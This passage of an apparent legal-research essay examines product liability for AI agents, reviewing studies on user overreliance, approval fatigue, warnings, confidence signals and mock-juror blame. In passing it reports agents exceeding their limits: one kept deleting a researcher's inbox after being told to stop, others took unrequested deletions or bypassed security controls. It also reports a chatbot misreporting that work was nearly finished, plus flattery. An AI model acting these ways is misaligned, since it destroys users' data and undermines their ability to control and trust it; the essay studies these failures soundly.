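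If this also holds for agents, a long report on how carefully an agent compared some scans could reassure the user without giving her more reason to believe the scans were duplicates. The researchers suspect that training contributes to the problem, because the people who rate models' answers tend to prefer detailed ones.

Users did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. When the researchers included only cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, users' calibration error for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.264 to 0.150, and discrimination rose from 0.589 to 0.694. But wording that matches the model's confidence can still mislead users if that confidence is inaccurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that recent models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks.

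### A good model in the hands of the public

People using a model have to give it the right information as well as judge its answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how well ordinary people manage this in a trial with 1,298 UK adults. Participants responded to medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden and severe headache, as if they were at home. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Doctors had agreed on the best course of action beforehand, and a separate group had listed the relevant conditions.

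Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone picked the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

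Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, depending on the model, but users often left it out of their final answers. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

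The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues doubted that better test scores would necessarily help real users. They also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did, so a company that tested its product only this way would have overestimated how well it worked.

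This could matter for the agent that prepared a medication schedule. Its maker may show that it calculates doses almost perfectly from complete records, but patients will sometimes upload the wrong letter or leave out a drug. Under the EU directive, safety depends on reasonably foreseeable use, and after this trial the maker would find it hard to argue that incomplete information was unforeseeable.

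### What people say about mistakes

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people, representative of the US population, 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026).

People are also fairly sure that they can catch the mistakes. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked people how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the accuracy of chatbots' responses:

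| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely confident | 13.8% |
| Quite confident | 30.9% |
| Moderately confident | 34.5% |
| Somewhat confident | 16.2% |
| Not at all confident | 4.6% |

The participants in Steyvers's experiments were different people from the 79% who were at least moderately confident, and they weren't allowed to look up the trivia answers, as a chatbot's users can. Even so, a discrimination score of about 0.59 gives little support for that confidence.

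People may place too much confidence in language models partly because they judge them as they judge each other. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. We assume this friend also writes good sentences, and we are usually right. The same reasoning can fail with a language model, which may explain a drug interaction correctly and then misread the patient's weight.

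*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reviews earlier research on whether people can predict when a model will succeed. One study found that people were only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. Another found that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. If that trend continues, users could find it harder to judge when to check an agent's work as agents improve.

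### Approving without reading

An agent that asks for permission gives its user a chance to catch a mistake. The best evidence on how often users take that chance comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company replaced most permission requests in its coding agent with an automated check. Users had been approving 97% of the requests. That doesn't prove they weren't reading them, because most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they could be critical when they had something meaningful to read.

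The company's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and once per session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

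These testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they weren't working on their own projects, but they were professionals who knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Even if ordinary users were twice as careful, they would still approve nearly three-quarters of the dangerous commands.

These results can replace one of the invented numbers in the earlier worked example. The broad confirmation step in that example was worth its cost only if it stopped at least 22.5% of destructive acts, so it would fail the risk-utility test if users caught 13.6%. An automated check that stopped 89% would prevent $356,000 of harm a month, so a plaintiff might do better to propose that instead. However, checks on coding commands may not work as well on family photographs.

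In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US adults who didn't work in software, and so were more like the woman with the lost photographs. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Twelve of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, although nothing in the task called for it.

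Not all of these approvals were careless. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, presumably because they thought it was a good idea even though it went beyond the task. They also had nothing real at stake, since no one's own timesheet disappeared.

Yan also let a second group of 35 people set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Participants reported high control under every arrangement, including this one, which protected them least. A maker shouldn't put much weight on surveys in which users say they feel in control.

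Some approval requests are also hard to judge even when the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. If the woman had approved a command she didn't understand, a court should hesitate to treat her click as acceptance of the risk.

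*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports similar pressures among software practitioners, whose repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. An agent that learns from past approvals which actions to take without asking could therefore mistake a tired user for a permissive one. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, concludes that the only alternative commercial agents offer to approving actions manually is often an automated reviewer, over which users may have little or no control.

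### What experience teaches

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users of its coding agent approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to a summary of the same research in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. So they were still paying attention, but had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

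This works if mistakes are visible and reversible, as they often are in programming, but much less well for permanent deletion. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

Experience is also a poor guide to how often an agent fails. A user who has given an agent ten tasks a day for a year without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about one in 1,200, at 95% confidence. She can't tell an agent that destroys something in one task in 5,000 from one that does so in one in a million. This assumes she would notice every failure.

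People might not notice an agent's more serious failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents fail the people who delegate work to them, then surveyed 73 experienced users. Participants expected the failures they rated as more serious, such as bypassing a security control or taking a major step without asking, to be harder to notice. The study didn't test whether people would miss these failures.

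Participants' memories were unreliable too. Before reading any examples in the survey, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. How often people mentioned a type of failure unprompted was unrelated to how many had experienced it. A court that asked a few users how agents usually go wrong would therefore get a distorted picture.

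People who had experienced a failure rated it at least 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who had only read about it, and they were more willing to delegate again. One participant had thrown away an agent's work and redone it by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious.

These results suggest that expectations fall with use, but they could also reflect who was surveyed. People who found a failure intolerable may have stopped using agents, so they wouldn't have qualified for a survey of experienced users. If so, the results would be weak evidence of what the public as a whole would accept. Also, only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and nearly half of the participants were software engineers.

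People who have never used an agent are no better informed. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent, and some thought they had to break every task into single steps. They learned what the agent could do by trial and error, and their understanding remained incomplete. None of these studies compared people's guesses about how often an agent would make a particular serious mistake with how often it actually did. That comparison would be the most important evidence for a consumer expectations case.

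### How much error would people accept?

Researchers have asked this more directly about other machines. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic risk. Some respondents judged self-driving cars and others judged ordinary ones. A self-driving car had to be four to five times as safe as an ordinary car for as many people to tolerate it. Half of the respondents considered the risk broadly acceptable only when it was about a hundred times lower than the current risk on the roads.

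Waymo's own analysis now puts its cars slightly past the first of these standards for injury crashes, but they are still far from meeting the second. Both standards came from the same survey, so the level of safety people require depends heavily on whether "acceptable" means a risk they would put up with or one that no longer bothers them.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan looked for the reasons behind such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. The reasons included a general distrust of algorithms and most people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this would expect to be less safe after switching to a car that is only as safe as the average driver. Users of agents might reason the same way if they think they are unusually careful with their files.

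A smaller study, *Should Artificial Intelligence Have Lower Acceptable Error Rates Than Humans?* (Lenskjold et al., 2023), surveyed radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital where an AI system that assessed knee X-rays for osteoarthritis had misclassified its first patient. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from people. They asked for a much smaller improvement than the respondents in the driving survey did, perhaps because they knew how often their human colleagues made mistakes.

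It is tempting to apply these ratios to agents. If human assistants wrongly destroyed files in one job in 10,000, the results would look like this:

| Standard | How much lower the machine's error rate must be | Implied limit for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology staff (Lenskjold and colleagues) | 1.7 times | One in 17,000 |
| Tolerable risk (Liu and colleagues) | 4 to 5 times | One in 40,000 to 50,000 |
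| Broadly acceptable risk (Liu and colleagues) | 100 times | One in a million |

The strictest limit is about 60 times as demanding as the most lenient. Participants in these studies were not thinking about files, and very few people know the human error rate that the calculation starts from. The only finding that seems safe to carry over is that people want machines to make fewer mistakes than humans, though how many fewer varies greatly with the task and the question asked.

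People also care about what kind of mistake a system makes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at something easy than after it failed at something hard. Keeping a file that the user said to keep is easy, so failing to do so once might damage trust more than failing several times to recognise duplicate scans. Surveying people only about a single acceptable error rate would not capture this difference.

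For language models, the newer evidence is mostly about what failures people tolerate. In the interviews behind *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), people who felt that AI had expanded what they could do kept using it after serious failures. One woman's chatbot repeatedly told her that an investor presentation was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make it herself. She still did not intend to give up the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found something similar among people who posted about OpenClaw, an AI agent. They rarely quit after repeated failures. Instead, they changed the agent's model or gave it easier tasks, and stopped expecting it to behave consistently.

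Continuing to use a product shows only that someone thinks it is worth having despite its faults. It doesn't show that they have accepted its errors, though a maker might argue that it does. Drivers kept buying cars before airbags were common, but that didn't mean they thought airbags were unnecessary.

### What a survey could prove in court

American courts regularly admit consumer surveys in disputes over trademarks and advertising. The role of such surveys in a case about an agent's design would depend on the state.

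California leaves little room for surveys of consumer expectations, because a survey normally reaches the jury through an expert and *Soule* limits expert evidence on what consumers expect. A survey might still help the judge decide whether the consumer expectations test applies. If nearly everyone believed that an agent would leave alone a file it was told to keep, the maker could hardly claim that consumers have no usable expectation. If people's guesses about how often an agent would see through a suicidal student's pretext ranged from "always" to "hardly ever", the judge would have good reason to have that case decided under the risk-benefit test.

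Nevada lets jurors hear experts on what a reasonable consumer would expect, so a survey could matter more there. A useful survey would have to ask people like the product's buyers about the specific failure, preferably before the lawsuit made the news. The 70% figure from May 2025 doesn't meet this standard because it is about mistakes by generative AI in general.

The driving studies are also limited as evidence of expectations because they measure what people want. Someone may want a self-driving car to be a hundred times as safe as an ordinary one but expect it to be only twice as safe. The consumer expectations test concerns what people expect, so a plaintiff who relied on what they want would be asking for more safety than the test requires.

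In the EU and the UK, a survey can't settle the safety standard, because the standard doesn't depend on what users actually expect. But a survey could help show how widely the public knows about a risk. In the infected blood case, a representative survey about hepatitis would have been much better evidence than the authorities' newspaper cuttings.

Research on what users do may be more useful to a European court than research on what they think, because it helps show which uses a maker should have foreseen. If a product's only protection against permanent deletion is a request for approval, its maker would have to explain why it expected users to be more careful than the testers who approved dangerous commands.

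## Do warnings and error rates change what users and jurors think?

A maker that wants users to be more careful can tell them about its agent's errors. The agent that tidied the woman's folder could have shown "AI can make mistakes" under every message. Its website could have stated that the agent destroys something valuable in one of every 20,000 tasks. Or, before deleting a particular pair of scans, the agent could have told her it wasn't sure they were duplicates.

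Warnings and error rates might make people rely on the agent less, but a user who starts rejecting good deletions as often as bad ones has mostly made the agent less useful. Researchers call the aim appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. To measure this, an experiment has to count separately how often people follow right advice and wrong advice.

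### A general notice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, counted both in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers deliberately made much of the advice wrong.

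One group saw the advice alone. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know the user's full situation. The other two groups saw advice with the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. The results for the LSAT questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, were:

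| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Advice that only implied the answer | 58% | 37% |

The reminder was the only change that made people significantly better at separating right advice from wrong. They followed right advice about 1.6 times as often as wrong advice with the reminder, and about 1.2 times as often without it. An earlier experiment, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that a warning about possible inaccuracies helped people detect a model's fabrications without significantly lowering their belief in its true statements.

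But the LSAT result comes from two questions, and the same reminder didn't significantly improve this ratio when people estimated the contents of the jars. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, describes the interventions in Bo's experiment as generally failing to improve appropriate reliance. The participants had also worked out their own answers before they saw the advice, which may have made them more critical, whereas someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder usually hasn't sorted the files first.

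Each participant saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues suspected that it would work less well over a longer period because of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, but they didn't test this. The closest evidence for agents is Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, where testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on. A line of small print under every message may be even easier to ignore, because it doesn't require a click as those requests did, and if the agent destroys something in one of every 20,000 tasks, the warning is a false alarm in the other 19,999.

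### Notices that models no longer give

Some general notices have become rarer. Sharma and colleagues report in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that contained a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images such as mammograms and chest X-rays, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer that varies with the severity of the case and the kind of question.

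*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a more recent audit, found disclaimers more often. It covered 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health treatment. About 11% of the answers included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, and 85% recommended seeing a professional. The audit covered different questions and probably counted disclaimers differently, so it doesn't show that disclaimers have become more common again since 2025.

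The models in this audit also adapted to the person asking. They recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and in 66% of answers to clinicians. They gave the disclaimer in 14% of answers to patients and caregivers and in 6% of answers to clinicians. This makes sense, since a psychiatrist doesn't need to be told that a chatbot is not a doctor. Leaving out useless warnings might also help people notice the remaining ones.

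It is hard to say how much protection users lost when the disclaimers disappeared. The loss would be substantial if the LSAT result also applied to medical questions, but close to zero if patients had already stopped reading the disclaimers.

### A stated accuracy figure

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the main early experiments on stated accuracy. In the first, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a machine learning model's prediction and could change their answer. Some people heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others heard that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests.

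All the groups saw the same predictions, but people who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the others did. Offering ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

Halfway through the study, all participants learned their own score and that the model had been right 80% of the time so far. The model's stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to its answer before this feedback, and 1.4% afterwards.

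Two more experiments varied how well the model actually performed. In one, 757 people heard that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. Which figure they had heard still mattered if they then learned that the model had been right every time, but it no longer mattered significantly if they learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time. In the other, 1,042 people heard figures that were further apart, 50% or 90%, and the difference mattered however well the model had performed.

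A user whose agent has never visibly failed is most like the people who saw the model get everything right, so a stated error rate might continue to influence her. But the figures for two agents would be much closer than 60% and 90%. An agent that avoids disaster in 99.995% of tasks causes disasters half as often as one that avoids it in 99.99%, and nothing in these experiments suggests that users would treat the two differently.

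Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model overall, without separating its right predictions from its wrong ones. A single accuracy figure would have done little to help people tell which predictions were right, because it applies equally to all of them. At most, people can use it to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

### Doubt about a particular answer

A signal that a chatbot is unsure can in principle do more than a warning shown on every answer, because it can appear only on some answers. In the survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice.

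The same researchers then ran an experiment in which 5,151 US adults each looked at a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, such as a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence.

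On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference was similar for right and wrong answers, so low-confidence signals made people slightly more doubtful of both. Participants only rated a screenshot and had nothing to decide, so the effect could be larger when people have to act on the answer.

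Part of the problem may be that people interpret confidence percentages differently. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or how closely the answer matched a source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer. A user who believed this would check less after seeing "85% confident" than one who understood that about one in seven such answers is wrong.

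Doubt expressed in ordinary words had a stronger effect on behaviour in an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could look things up, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but".

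| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half the answers with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half the answers with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person wording made people significantly more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal wording had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

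The researchers had added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt didn't indicate which ones were wrong. It probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Even then, they did no better than people who had never seen the AI's answers. They also became less willing to use the system, which gives its maker a commercial reason to leave the doubt out.

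Expressions of doubt should help more when they match the model's actual confidence. Users in Steyvers's experiments became better at recognising wrong answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. How the doubt is shown also matters. People in Bo's experiment who saw highlighting based on the model's own probabilities followed wrong advice less often, but they also tended to follow right advice less often. A word can be improbable just because the model could have used a synonym, so highlighting it may draw attention to a harmless choice of words.

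Giving people something to check may work better than telling them how sure the model is. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult questions with a model's help. They varied whether the model's answers came with an explanation and with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which served as an unintended warning.

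### Error rates in front of a jury

Error rates can also affect how people assign blame after something goes wrong. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 1,334 US adults acting as mock jurors, published in NEJM AI in 2025. About half read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the rest read about one who missed lung cancer. The patient or the family then sued. Each juror decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

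The researchers divided the jurors at random into five groups. One group read nothing about AI. Two groups read that an AI program had also missed the problem, and one of these learned that the program's false omission rate was 1%, meaning that 1% of the scans it called clear were not. The remaining groups read that the program had found the problem and the radiologist had not. One of them learned that its false discovery rate was 50%, meaning that half of the scans it flagged were actually clear. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient:

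| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% false discovery rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, people blamed the radiologist more for disagreeing with an AI program that turned out to be right. In the brain bleed case, stating the program's error rate reduced blame by 16 percentage points when the program had also missed the bleed and by 24 points when it had found it. The reductions in the cancer case were only 7 and 6 points. With roughly 136 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 740 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7 points.

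Bernstein thinks people fall into the trap of "thinking that AI is magic and gets everything perfect", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). On this view, jurors who learn that AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for a doctor who disagrees with it. This explains the 50% figure well, since a radiologist who overrules a program whose alerts are wrong half the time has a reasonable excuse.

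The 1% figure may have worked differently. If a program that rarely misses anything missed this bleed too, jurors could reasonably conclude that the bleed was hard to see. Disclosing a higher false omission rate, say 20%, should then help the doctor less, whereas it should help at least as much if the benefit comes from reminding jurors that AI is fallible. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it stated only one rate for each situation.

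The jurors also had much less information than a real jury would. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, consider this the study's main limitation. In a real trial, each side's lawyers would try to explain the error rate in their client's favor.

### Why a maker may not get the same sympathy

In Bernstein's study, a 50% false discovery rate helped the radiologist because it was a reason to distrust a program that someone else had made. If the patient had sued the program's maker, the same rate would have described the defendant's own product and might have made jurors less sympathetic to the maker.

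The jurors also judged a person's conduct, which can matter a great deal even when the AI performs the same. In a follow-up by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI program had correctly flagged. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it. The missed bleed and the patient's injury were the same in both cases, but the radiologist who looked twice appeared to have taken more care.

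An agent's maker takes care months in advance, through testing and safeguards, and doesn't look at the woman's folder before the agent deletes anything. Jurors may find this kind of care harder to appreciate. In a strict liability case, they may not be asked whether the maker was careful.

A radiologist can't know in advance that a particular scan is one where the AI is right and they are wrong, but the maker in the earlier worked example can predict about 500 losses a month. Jurors might respect the maker for publishing that figure, or resent it for releasing the agent despite knowing about the losses.

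Other experiments on AI and blame have also asked people to judge doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI program's treatment recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that American jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations. Their own study looks at legal systems where court-appointed experts determine liability instead of jurors, so it would be more relevant to a claim in much of Europe.

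Researchers could test this directly for agents by asking mock jurors whether the agent that deleted the photographs was defective. Some jurors would learn its error rate, and some would learn that the woman had seen the rate before she used it. If the effect were as large as the 16-point reduction in the brain bleed case, about 150 people per group would be enough. The researchers should also vary the rate and whether the agent had a recycle bin, because a low error rate might not impress jurors who knew how easily the maker could have prevented the loss.

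### What a disclosure would need to do for an agent

In all the experiments on users, people could read the answers before deciding what to do. But an agent may take hundreds of steps that its user never sees, and she can't know from a warning at sign-up which of them to stop.

Telling users an agent's error rate across all its tasks can even discourage them from checking its work. In the same worked example, the expected loss is four cents per task ($800 once in every 20,000 tasks), but checking a task costs nine cents of the user's time. A user who understood the rate perfectly would therefore not check at all.

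| Tasks the rate covers | Rate of destructive acts | Expected loss per task | Share of mistakes a check must catch to be worth nine cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1 in 20,000 | $0.04 | Never worth it |
| Tasks that involve deletion | 1 in 2,000 | $0.40 | 22.5% |
| The riskiest 1% of tasks | 1 in 400 | $2.00 | 4.5% |

So a useful error rate has to describe the kind of action the user is about to allow. As with confirmation requests, she is more likely to read a warning if it appears only for the riskiest actions. The agent, or a separate check, must therefore recognise those actions reliably. A maker that warns about everything to be safe brings back the false alarms.

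The warning should also describe the action's consequences rather than the model's confidence. "This will permanently delete 40 photographs that have no other copy" is easier to understand than "85% confident". Ordinary code can also verify most of it without the model, which matters because agents don't always report problems accurately. For the scans, the agent could show each supposed pair side by side, so that the woman could see they were two different photographs without needing an opinion about AI.

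She also has to see the warning in time. If she is asleep while the agent works, a warning can protect the photographs only if the agent waits for her answer or moves them to a recycle bin, where she can still recover them after reading the message the next morning.

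## Does a stated error rate lower the safety the law requires?

Suppose the maker of the folder-tidying agent had published that it destroys something valuable in about one of every 20,000 tasks. When the woman lost her father's photographs, the maker could have replied that she knew the risk and used the agent anyway. If courts accepted that argument, a maker could lower the legal standard for its own product by describing the product's faults.

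### The argument that it does

The maker's reply is strongest under the consumer expectations test. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints comment g to section 402A, which limits strict liability to products in a condition "not contemplated by the ultimate consumer". Users who have read and believe the published rate expect about one task in 20,000 to end badly, so an agent that does no worse than that passes the test.

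Makers could also argue from comment j, the drafters' note on warnings. It says that a seller who gives a warning may assume people will read and follow it, and that a product that is safe for those who do is not defective. This would help a maker that wrote "Back up your files first" more than one that published an error rate, because a rate doesn't tell users what to do.

Geistfeld's warranty theory contains a more careful version of the argument about expectations. An adequate warning about an inherent danger changes what consumers expect, but the maker can't disclaim the warranty itself. A term such as "we accept no liability for lost files" would therefore have no effect, but telling users how often the agent loses files could change what they expect. The distinction makes sense because only the error rate gives users a reason to make a backup.

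Geistfeld's version would protect fewer makers than it first appears to, because the danger has to be inherent and the warning adequate. Permanent deletion isn't inherent in tidying a folder, and an adequate warning should at least describe the danger that caused the harm. The whiskey example in comment i supports this second point. Good whiskey isn't unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is, even though its drinkers also knew that whiskey could harm them.

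Another weakness of the argument is that it puts no limit on the rate a maker may state. A maker whose agent destroys something in one in 20,000 tasks could publish a rate of one in 5,000, then let the agent become four times worse before it failed the test. Competition would discourage this if buyers compared rates, but buyers can't check the figures and may not care about the difference between two very small numbers.

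### Why a warning doesn't replace a safer design

Most American courts have refused to read comment j literally. The Texas Supreme Court case *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows why. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. A label on the tire, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned against ever combining those sizes. But Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim, so he assumed the rim was 16 inches too.

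An engineer testified that a stronger bead (the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tire on its rim) would have prevented the explosion. Goodrich's competitors had adopted such beads by the early 1980s, and Goodrich followed a year after it made Martinez's tire. Goodrich argued that the tire was safe for anyone who obeyed the label, and nobody claimed that the label was unclear.

The court upheld the verdict against Goodrich. It followed comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third), which requires a maker to design a risk out of a product when it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Users may never see a warning, may be inattentive, or may lack a reason to follow it. One of Goodrich's engineers had agreed at trial that people may miss a warning but will always encounter the design.

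The court still treated warnings as one factor for jurors to weigh, and thought that the small number of reported accidents involving tires with this label might have persuaded many juries. The dissenting judges would have held that the label made the tire reasonably safe.

A published error rate is a weaker defence than Goodrich's label was. Martinez could see from the label exactly which combination to avoid, while a user who knows that one task in 20,000 goes wrong can't tell which task it will be. If a clear instruction doesn't excuse a missing safety feature, an error rate shouldn't excuse the lack of one such as a recycle bin.

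The other half of comment l is more helpful to makers, because adequate instructions and warnings will normally be enough if nobody can reasonably design the risk away. Owen (2004), in *The Puzzle of Comment j*, argues that comment j has only ever covered products with unavoidable hazards, such as alcohol, tobacco and drugs. *Remove Child Before Washing* finds an obvious conflict between comment j, which lets a warning overcome a design flaw, and comment l, which doesn't. Most of that conflict disappears on Owen's reading.

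So a disclosure should matter most for the errors that remain after every check worth making. Suppose an agent that prepares medication schedules still occasionally misreads a patient's weight after those checks. American design law might then require nothing more than a clear warning about wrong doses, with advice to confirm each one with a pharmacist. Leaving out the warning could itself be a defect.

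### Recital 31

EU law reaches a similar result for a different reason. Under Recital 31 of the new directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". This is because the EU's safety standard is objective and doesn't change when one user reads a notice.

The words "otherwise defective" are open to interpretation. A strict judge might decide whether the agent is defective as if the maker had said nothing, in which case a warning would never make a difference. A more lenient judge would count the warning among the circumstances that determine whether the agent is defective, as Hickinbottom did with the instructions to surgeons in *Wilkes*. The lenient approach fits the directive better, since courts have to consider how the maker presents the product. Even so, a court seems unlikely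 to accept a sentence on a website as a substitute for a recycle bin.

A published error rate could also affect the standard indirectly, by becoming common knowledge. If newspapers repeated it until nearly everyone knew that agents sometimes erase folders, the risk would be more like that of the stone in the cherry pastry. One maker's system card is unlikely to make the risk that widely known.

Makers might try to narrow the intended use instead, for example with the warning "not for files without a backup". Recital 46 makes this difficult, because reasonably foreseeable use includes the ordinary use that follows from a product's design, as well as use that results from lawful and readily predictable human behaviour. An agent that will open any folder on a computer will predictably open some that nobody has backed up.

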